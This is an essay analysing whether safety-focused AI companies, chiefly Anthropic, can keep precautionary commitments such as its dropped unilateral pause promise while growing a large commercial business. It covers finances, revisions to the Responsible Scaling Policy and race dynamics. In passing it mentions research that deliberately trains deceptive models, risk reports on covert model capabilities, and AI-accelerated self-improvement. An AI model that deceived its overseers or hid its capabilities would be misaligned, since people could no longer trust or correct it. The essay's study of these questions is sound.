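# Can safety-focused AI companies keep precautionary commitments while selling AI at scale?

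## What have safety-focused AI companies promised, and how big is the business they run?

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that makes the Claude family of AI models. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on November 19, 2026, after its initial public offering (IPO), or first sale of shares to the public, raised a record $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). In its prospectus, the document that gives investors information about the company and its risks, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society if not developed and deployed responsibly". An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or ruin from which humanity could not recover.

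A warning in a prospectus is weak evidence of what a company believes, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves against later lawsuits. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's list fills about 94 of roughly 300 pages and includes common risks such as competition and regulation. But the warning about extinction matches what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said for years outside legal filings. He puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

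### The companies

"Safety-focused" describes what a company publicly claims about itself, not whether it is safe, and many people dispute the claim. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that many researchers Adler knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed.

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Former employees interviewed for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) said the founders left mainly because they felt that OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. The company says it wants a "race to the top", in which good safety practice at one firm pushes its rivals to match it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its *Form S-1 Registration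 Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its stated aim was that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most valuable work at least as well as people, should benefit all of humanity. It added a for-profit arm in 2019 to pay for computing power, and in October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation.

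Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, Google's parent, an ordinary corporation that earns most of its money from advertising. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the ambition of "solving intelligence". Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with another in-house laboratory, Google Brain, in 2023. Because it belongs to Alphabet, DeepMind has no share price of its own and does not depend on outside investors to fund its computing, but it also has no separate legal duty to pursue a public purpose alongside profit.

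### How a safety framework works

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are all frontier developers, meaning they train AI models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached, known as frontier models. Each has published a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. The details differ, but all three use conditional rules, under which the company must take certain steps before going further if a model has a given ability.

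In 2025, for example, Anthropic's framework set a capability threshold for biological weapons, a level of dangerous ability that called for stricter safeguards. A model reached the threshold if it could significantly help a person with only a basic scientific education make and use such a weapon. Staff tested a new model for that ability before release. If it clearly fell short, Anthropic could release it under its standard safeguards, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). If the model had the ability, or if staff could not rule it out after testing, the company had to apply a stricter set, ASL-3, before releasing it. ASL-3 included filters to catch requests for help with weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who holds them run it.

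So a company can normally still sell a product that crosses a threshold, as long as it adds the required safeguards. It has to hold the product back only if it cannot build them in time. The company itself decides what counts as significant help, runs most of the tests and judges whether the filters are good enough.

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research may soon matter more than its biological-weapons threshold. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus of November 2, 2026, that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". That means Claude may soon speed up Anthropic's research enough to trigger further safety rules. This is a step towards recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable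 AI systems with less and less human work. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making this process the core of the business plan, since Anthropic says it would lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, investors are paying for the same ability that calls for extra caution. A biological-weapons threshold involves no such conflict, because hardly any customers want the ability it covers.

### Four kinds of promise

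Safety-focused AI companies have made four kinds of safety commitments, and some cost far more to keep than others.

In its first RSP, of September 2023, Anthropic made a unilateral promise to pause, meaning that it would stop training or releasing models until its safeguards were adequate, whatever its rivals did. It dropped the promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. On the morning of the Nasdaq listing, Amodei nevertheless said that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business or political pressure. The prospectus is more guarded, at least as Mowshowitz reads it, because Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will take the other steps towards a slower pace only if the whole industry does. Amodei also gave no test or threshold for his pledge,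 so outsiders cannot tell when Anthropic has broken it.

Companies typically use safety frameworks to promise specific safeguards, as in the biology rule. These safeguards take engineering time and computing power, and filters will block some customers' harmless work, but the company still releases the model and earns money from it.

Companies also promise to publish the framework itself, the results of tests, and accounts of what went wrong. Publishing lets outsiders notice when a company breaks its other promises, though it doesn't make a model safer by itself. It does the company little harm beyond embarrassment and occasionally helping a competitor. A stock-market listing can lead to more disclosure, as the sentence about accelerated progress shows, because a company that sells shares to the public must legally tell investors about matters that could affect them, including its own safety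 rules.

The last kind is a promise to refuse certain uses or customers. Anthropic refused to let the United States government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump announced an order to all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) designated Anthropic a national security risk. The two sides are still fighting over that designation in court. A refusal like this is easier to check than a judgement about "adequate" safeguards, because the customer has good reason to make it public. It is also narrow, since Anthropic lost one very large customer but kept selling the same models to its other customers.

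Only a pause would therefore conflict with a company's whole business at once. The cost of a pause would depend on the size of that business.

### The size of the business

Anthropic's revenue for July to September 2026 was $16.96 billion, about 12 times the $1.38 billion it made in the same months of 2025. Nolan (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. Anthropic's "run rate", which projects recent sales over a full year, was $4 billion in July 2025 and more than $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. It had passed $47 billion by May, according to Anthropic (2026). Most of this money comes from businesses. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers were each bringing in at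 least $100,000 a year, and about 250 of them were each bringing in more than $10 million.

Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company blames the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a far larger net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year. That figure is a poor measure of the business's performance, because $94 billion of it is an accounting adjustment tied to earlier financing.

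Investors put $65 billion into Anthropic in May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion. Reports of its November share sale give different totals because they don't all count the same shares. The $81.3 billion total leaves out extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy. Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed that the banks had bought all of these, bringing the number sold to 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) gives a total of $119.5 billion because it also counts a separate private sale of $26 billion.

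Estimates of Anthropic's market value seem to differ partly because they count shares differently. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price and about $1.75 trillion at the first day's closing price of $97.17. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) gives the second figure. Both figures seem to count all potential shares, including those the company has promised but not yet issued. During that first day, Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed only $1.27 trillion at almost the same share price, so it must have counted fewer shares. Fortune later reported a fall from $1.76 trillion to nearer $1 trillion, but part of that drop may reflect a different share count. Anthropic employs about 5,300 people.

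OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027, and the nearest equivalent figures for it come from leaks. The revenue and valuation below are from *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Bloomberg story that cites an unnamed person. The computing figure is from a July presentation described in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

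| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | about 47% | nearly 50% |
| Growth on a year earlier | about twelvefold | nearly threefold |
| Valuation, November 2026 | about $1.5 trillion at the offer price | $1.25 trillion in a private funding round |
| Computing and infrastructure | $895.4 billion in signed commitments | about $856 billion in projected spending, 2026 to 2030 |

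The rows are less comparable than they look, because the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently and the last row compares contracts Anthropic has signed, some of them running for many years, with a five-year forecast. Still, OpenAI clearly depends more on future growth. It spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). In its July presentation, OpenAI projected that revenue would rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, and that its cash outflows would exceed its inflows by $278 billion over that period.

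### Why the computing bills demand growth

An AI company needs computing power, or "compute", both to train new models and to run existing ones for customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. Capacity rented at short notice costs far more than capacity booked years ahead, and the third-quarter loss shows how damaging that extra expense can be. Anthropic has therefore booked ahead, and by early November its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure.

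Anthropic owes much of this money whether or not anyone uses Claude, but roughly 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by how much they use. Many contracts let these customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, little more than one percent of what it has since committed to spend. It is trying to move large customers onto multi-year deals with fixed minimum payments. It told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". Without that growth it would not generate the cash to meet its commitments.

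About $70 billion of Anthropic's spending commitments falls due within twelve months. Four quarters of revenue at the third-quarter pace would bring in $68 billion, which also has to cover salaries and all other expenses. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before the share sale, so it could afford to hold back a model for some months. But even if it had kept all of the $119.5 billion, the two sums together would cover less than a third of its spending commitments. The rest has to come from customers or from investors who expect future sales.

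Long contracts also reduce how much money a company would save by pausing. A company that rents machines by the month can stop paying for them when it stops training a model, but one that has signed for years of capacity keeps paying for idle machines unless it can resell the time or use them for other work. Meanwhile, rivals would keep improving their models and cutting their prices. Price reductions and contractual discounts already took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026, even without a pause.

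## Why would a company that fears AI build and sell it?

Anthropic chose to take on these bills. Its founders thought the world would be safer with a cautious company among the leading AI developers, and *Core views on AI safety* (2023) contains most of their reasoning. OpenAI had made the same case more briefly in its 2018 statement of principles, the Charter. Amodei has revisited parts of it in his essays.

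The argument has four steps. Powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does. Making it safe requires research on the most capable models, and only a company that builds them can do that research properly. Building them costs so much that the company has to sell them. And a company that leads the market can set standards that rivals copy and can get governments to listen. Someone could accept all four steps and still think the company should not exist, because it might speed up the AI race even while doing useful safety work.

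### Is powerful AI coming anyway?

In 2023 Anthropic estimated the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%. It based this forecast on scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's performance and the amount of computation and data used to train it. The computation used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and some obstacles that had looked serious in 2019, including logical reasoning, had been overcome. Anthropic also acknowledged that its whole view might be "completely wrongheaded".

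Amodei sounded surer in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published in January 2026. In passages that the computing engineer Glenn Lockwood quotes, Amodei describes a "smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities" and suggests that AI may be only a year or two from building its successor on its own. He also concedes that AI may not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagines, a caveat that Mowshowitz quotes and mostly accepts in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Anthropic's November warning to investors about accelerated progress suggests that events since the essay have favoured the forecast over the caveat.

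All this is evidence that AI will keep improving if people keep paying for it. Saying it will improve "anyway" is a stronger claim, that rivals would pay for it at about the same pace if the cautious company stayed out. Development would probably continue, given how much OpenAI alone plans to spend on computing, but the pace is less certain. Several of Anthropic's founders, who now treat rapid progress as a given, did a good deal to bring it about. While at OpenAI, they worked out scaling laws for AI in 2019 and then led the training of GPT-3, which Anthropic calls arguably the first modern large language model.

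Quartz reads Amodei's essay as making the uncomfortable argument that the prize is too great for anyone to trust the companies in the AI race to slow it down. If so, powerful AI is probably coming anyway, but the same distrust applies to Anthropic, which is also in the race.

### Does safety research need frontier models?

Anthropic gave four reasons why safety research needs large models. The worst problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models; one is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a person judge the answer. Researchers need to see how safety methods behave as models grow. And if large models are very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably have to come from large models. Anthropic thought that paying for access to another company's model would not be enough, because some of the work involves retraining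 a model or examining its internal workings. OpenAI similarly wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

These reasons apply to only part of the field. Anthropic's early successes in interpretability, the study of how a network computes its answers, came from small language models, and some of its staff had earlier done similar work on vision models. To study deception, the company planned to deliberately train models to be deceptive, using ones too weak to do harm because doing this to a powerful model would be dangerous. A well-equipped university could do much of this work.

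A company can also build a frontier model without selling it, as Anthropic once did. It trained the first Claude in spring 2022, prioritised safety research over a public release, and began deploying the model only when the gap between it and the public state of the art had narrowed. One reason Anthropic gave for going beyond research is that an organisation has to learn how to build new safety methods into real systems quickly, and the other obvious reason is money.

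### Who pays for the research?

Anthropic's *Core views* did not argue that frontier models need revenue. It said that training one still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it expected to need "substantial resources", but did not say they had to come from customers. The work is expensive now, as Anthropic's computing bills show. But Google DeepMind can rely on Alphabet for computing, and one well-known laboratory is trying to operate on investors' money without a product to sell.

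Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people, and SSI promised that a safe one would be its only product and that it would release nothing before it. The forecasting company FutureSearch, in *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, estimates that SSI has raised about $8 billion and employs roughly 50 people. As of November 25, 2026, SSI had released no model, product or paper. Most of the money came in July, when the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment and access to hardware that would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. NVIDIA didn't disclose the amount, but eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever's SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) gives the figure most reports use, $5 billion.

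A laboratory can raise billions of dollars without selling anything, but it is still unclear whether it can reach the frontier that way. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued that SSI was closer to its rivals than funding totals suggested, because they use much of their computing power to serve customers and devote much of their staff's time to product features. Patel replied that OpenAI, by public estimates, was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, while SSI had raised $3 billion in total. A year later, SSI's total funding is still less than the $9.7 billion that Anthropic spent on research computing in the first half of 2026. The NVIDIA hardware may narrow the gap, and FutureSearch expects SSI to have a frontier-class model around June 2030.

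Secrecy also limits how much SSI can help others with safety. Other developers can't use research they have never seen, and they can't learn how to release AI carefully from a company that releases nothing. Sutskever conceded part of this to Patel, saying that staying out of the market spares a company the "rat race" but that people find powerful AI hard to imagine until they see it. Patel added that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. Sutskever answered "Maybe" when Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence.

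SSI has also faced commercial pressure. Some of its investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). One investor said in August that a launch was days away, but nothing appeared. FutureSearch gives a 40% chance that SSI will still have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028.

### The race to the top

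A company with products can try to influence its rivals through competition, which SSI cannot do for now. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted to "make safety something on which AI companies compete". If Anthropic can show that a company with strict safeguards can succeed commercially, rivals without such safeguards have a weaker excuse and may look careless to customers and regulators.

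Anthropic (2026) assessed how well this had worked when it published version 3.0 of the RSP. It wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first version, and that some companies had built biological-weapons filters much like those in ASL-3. It also credited voluntary frameworks, including its own, with helping to shape rules in California, New York and the European Union that require frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk.

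Anthropic is assessing its own work here, but outside researchers agree on the main facts. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since 2023 and describes the frameworks as a foundation for the new laws.

Anthropic's apparent influence on other companies' safety frameworks and on regulation is the best evidence that taking part has done some good, though it is hard to say how much. OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written similar frameworks without Anthropic's example, and adopting a framework is much easier than following it when doing so hurts the company. The rules Anthropic cites are mainly about transparency, so they make a company's precautions easier to see without necessarily making them stronger.

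Anthropic's larger hope was that evidence of a model crossing a capability threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act together. By its own account, that hope failed. Its staff often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Claude passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. The company also wrote that safety had made little progress with the federal government, whose policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

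When one company weakens its safety commitments, rivals can also follow. Williams and Freund worry that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's RSP will use its 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own. But they welcome one new clause, in which Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if those work better and cost about the same.

Anthropic was a much smaller business when it published the first RSP, its most widely copied example, so the RSP is weak evidence that influence requires sales on the scale of 2026. The ASL-3 filters are a better argument for size, because having a widely used product let Anthropic show that the filters were feasible at a reasonable cost.

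### When does taking part lower the total risk?

Take the risk of an AI catastrophe in a world without the company as the starting point. If the company takes part, its own models add some risk, *r*. Its products and fundraising may push rivals to move faster or take less care, which adds *a*. Its research, its example and its influence on law remove some risk, *d*. Taking part lowers the total only if

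*d* > *r* + *a*

Adding risks together like this is a reasonable simplification when the risks are small. Strictly, *r* should be marginal risk, the danger that the company adds given the danger that rivals' models already pose, because a customer who couldn't buy Claude would probably buy a rival's model instead.

The numbers below are invented. They start from a 10% chance of catastrophe without the company, and *r*, *a* and *d* are in percentage points.

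| Invented case | *r* | *a* | *d* | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company stays out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| The company takes part | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 9.5% |
| The same, but it spurs rivals more | 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 10.5% |
| The same, but its research and example achieve less | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 10.5% |

A change of one point in either *a* or *d* turns a benefit into a harm, and nobody can estimate these quantities that precisely. Amodei's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity spans a range of 15 points.

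The value of *d* also depends on how hard the safety problem is. Anthropic described three possibilities in 2023. If safety is easy, catastrophe was never likely and the company has little risk to remove. Anthropic expected to do the most good in the middle case, where the danger is real but enough research can overcome it. In the worst case, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and the company's job would be to gather evidence of this and "sound the alarm" so that the world stops building it. Anthropic wrote that it should always act as though the worst case might be true until it has sufficient evidence otherwise. But its experience with biology suggests that evidence of danger may be too ambiguous to persuade anyone, so *d* may be smallest in the case where *r* is largest.

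### Has Anthropic sped up its rivals?

Anthropic recognised this danger from the start. It wrote in 2023 that it must make every effort to prevent safety-motivated research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, and that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable. Holding back the first Claude was consistent with this policy, but a race started anyway. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced a competing chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks later.

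That is probably the clearest case of one company's product hurrying another company, and the product was OpenAI's. The criticism of Anthropic concerns what it did afterwards. In *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists, a critic alleges that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. The critic says Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. Whatever its leaders said in private, Anthropic now earns more than OpenAI and is setting a pace that other companies have to match.

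Some safety research contributes to both *d* and *a*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This makes models better behaved and more useful, and therefore easier to sell. Anthropic noted in 2023 that people who work on AI safety often argue about whether the technique "really" was safety research. The company believes it was, partly because later safety methods built on it. Both views can be right, in which case the work counts on both sides of the inequality.

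The effect of fundraising is harder to trace. Anthropic's funding round in May 2026 and its record share sale showed investors what a frontier developer could be worth, and by November private investors were valuing OpenAI on a similar scale. But enthusiasm for AI raises the valuations of all AI companies, so the order of the deals doesn't prove that one caused the next. Two departures from OpenAI had a clearer effect, since each created another well-funded developer. Anthropic's founders left largely over safety, and Sutskever left to build a safe superintelligence.

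In *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, a set of notes on the 2023 essay, Andy Matuschak complains that the essay does not discuss incentives. Matuschak argues that founders, funders and employees would all face strong pressure to accelerate, and that a company that expects to resist needs to explain how. Matuschak also asks why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. The spread of safety frameworks has since partly answered that question. But Anthropic's growth has made the complaint about incentives more pressing, because *a* probably rises with the company's size and nothing guarantees that *d* will keep up.

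### Can every competitor use the same argument?

Other developers can make the same argument. OpenAI's 2018 Charter said the company had to be at the cutting edge to address the effects of artificial general intelligence, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Anthropic's founders worked at OpenAI, and former employees told Nolan that the founders had thought its leaders were not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. If every developer believes that it is the careful one and that the others will go ahead regardless, all of them go ahead. Each can then point to the others as proof that powerful AI was coming anyway. The same trap appears in formal models of racing developers.

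A defender can reply that an argument isn't false just because a bad company can use it. Whether the condition holds depends on the company. One with weak filters and little published research has a high *r* and a low *d*, so it fails however sincerely its leaders believe the argument, but a more careful company might pass.

The reply is logically valid, but it depends on facts that each company judges for itself and is tempted to judge in its own favor. It also gets weaker as more companies join. The first safety framework gave other companies something to copy, but a twelfth presumably adds much less, even though a twelfth competitor can still speed up the race.

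OpenAI's Charter once gave the company a partial way out of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. A company that believed its own argument for building AI could accept this rule, because the argument requires only that somebody careful lead. But OpenAI would have decided which projects qualified, and the promise was never tested. OpenAI's new principles of April 2026 no longer include it, according to Euronews (2026). That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology broadly so that nobody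 holds the ring, which for OpenAI means releasing more of it.

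## Why did the promise to pause not last?

Anthropic's promise to pause depended only on Anthropic itself, whereas OpenAI's Charter clause depended on another project getting close to AGI. In its first RSP, of September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures, even if this meant falling behind a competitor. The only exception was an emergency in which a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would have to consult governments and argue publicly for loosening its rules.

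The promise lasted 29 months. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the earlier versions show how the policy changed during that time.

| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Creates the AI Safety Levels and the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Keeps the promise; replaces fixed tests with a broader case for safety; moves full testing from every three months to every six |
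| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the AI-research threshold in two; ends the promise to write tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Exempts ASL-3 security from having to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Rewrites the whole policy and drops the unilateral promise |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | States that Anthropic remains free to pause; clarifies the AI-research threshold |
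| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Revises the AI-research threshold again; guarantees full risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

Version 3.4 was still the current one when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, 2026.

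Several of the early changes made the policy easier to comply with, though Anthropic gave a reason for each. For example, it exempted insiders in the same month that it first activated ASL-3, arguing that a weapon-maker was more likely to trick a public model into helping than to get a model from an employee who stole it. The central promise survived these changes. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) repeated the commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". But a footnote in version 2.0 added a much wider exception than the one for rogue states. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because doing so would add little to the danger. Sixteen months later, that reasoning had become the main argument for rewriting the policy.

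### What Anthropic put in its place

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two are nearly the same for the biological-weapons threshold described earlier, where Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and expects to meet its recommendation for the industry.

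For AI that can automate or greatly speed up research, the recommendation is about results, while Anthropic's own plan is mostly a list of work. Under the recommendation, a developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more able to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. Anthropic plans to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, test Claude's behaviour and try to break its own filters. A company could do all of this and still fall short of the recommended result. Anthropic accepts this, since it says it cannot alone guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

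A Frontier Safety Roadmap turns the plans into dated goals, which Anthropic calls public targets and "not hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal system that could defeat Anthropic's own chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the outside hackers in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished this in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken goals just because it cannot meet them. If it misses one, it has to report the failure but does not have to stop training.

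The company must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months that describes its models' dangerous abilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its argument about misaligned models into separate claims, such as that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists the ways the argument might be wrong. This gives outsiders far more to examine and dispute than a statement that a model falls under ASL-2 or ASL-3. But Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the argument is good enough.

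Anthropic's 2023 promise required a pause when inadequate safeguards created a high risk. The new policy can let the company continue even if it concludes that AI across the industry poses a high risk. If it cites its own low marginal risk as a reason to continue, its published report must also compare it with competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

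### When would Anthropic still have to stop?

Version 3.0 still includes some promises to delay, in Appendix A, but they depend on what competitors do. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, which now means models that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Scenario | What has to be true | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has such a model or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
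| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay until it can |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

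The table does not cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them has weak or secret safeguards. Anthropic then has no clear lead and cannot show that all its competitors are careful, so neither promise to delay applies.

That gap matters now because Anthropic, in a prospectus amendment of November 10, went beyond its earlier warning and said it had met the AI-research threshold (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, and did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have crossed it. Since Appendix A covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", the first half of the lead scenario may now be true, but the second half almost certainly isn't if Amodei is right that American frontier companies are rarely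 more than a few months apart.

Anthropic can still choose to pause. After readers of version 3.0 asked about this, Anthropic added a sentence to version 3.1 saying that it may pause whenever it thinks appropriate. It called this a clarification, which is fair because nothing in version 3.0 prevented a pause. But any company is free to pause, even one with no safety policy. In late November, Amodei said that Anthropic was using this freedom to delay training its next model by at least six weeks.

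### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic describes the difficulty as a collective action problem, in which each company's sensible choice depends on what the others do. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses the research and influence that were its reasons for taking part. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had stopped. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

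Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, told TIME in February 2026 that stopping training would not have helped anyone, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while AI was advancing rapidly and competitors were "blazing ahead". He denied that the rewrite was a U-turn. He said that if competitors were openly handling catastrophic risk well, Anthropic would do as well or better.

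Anthropic also dropped the promise for a practical reason, which was that no single company may be able to put some safeguards for the most capable models in place. It cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that security able to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Unclear test results made it harder to persuade governments to give that help. Anthropic says it could have kept the promise by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined their purpose.

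This explains why Anthropic might have been unable to keep the promise at the highest levels, but not why it had to remove the promise at lower levels, where it had already found ASL-3 feasible at a reasonable cost. It could have promised to stop selling a model if its biological-weapons filters failed, and made an exception only for defences against the best state hackers. Instead, it promises to maintain those filters but no longer has a general rule that it must stop if it can't.

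The problem was not new in 2026. Anthropic says that when it wrote the first RSP, it already recognised that some later safeguards would be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone, and hoped that governments would help by then. So the 2023 promise partly relied on governments acting, though its wording put the whole burden on Anthropic.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would be valuable now, since current models show these problems clearly, and he wants companies to slow down together. This is a good argument against the immediate pause that some people were demanding in 2023. But it hardly applies to Anthropic's own promise, which would have taken effect only once a model was too dangerous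 for the company's existing safeguards. The company could have used the extra time to build the missing safeguards.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

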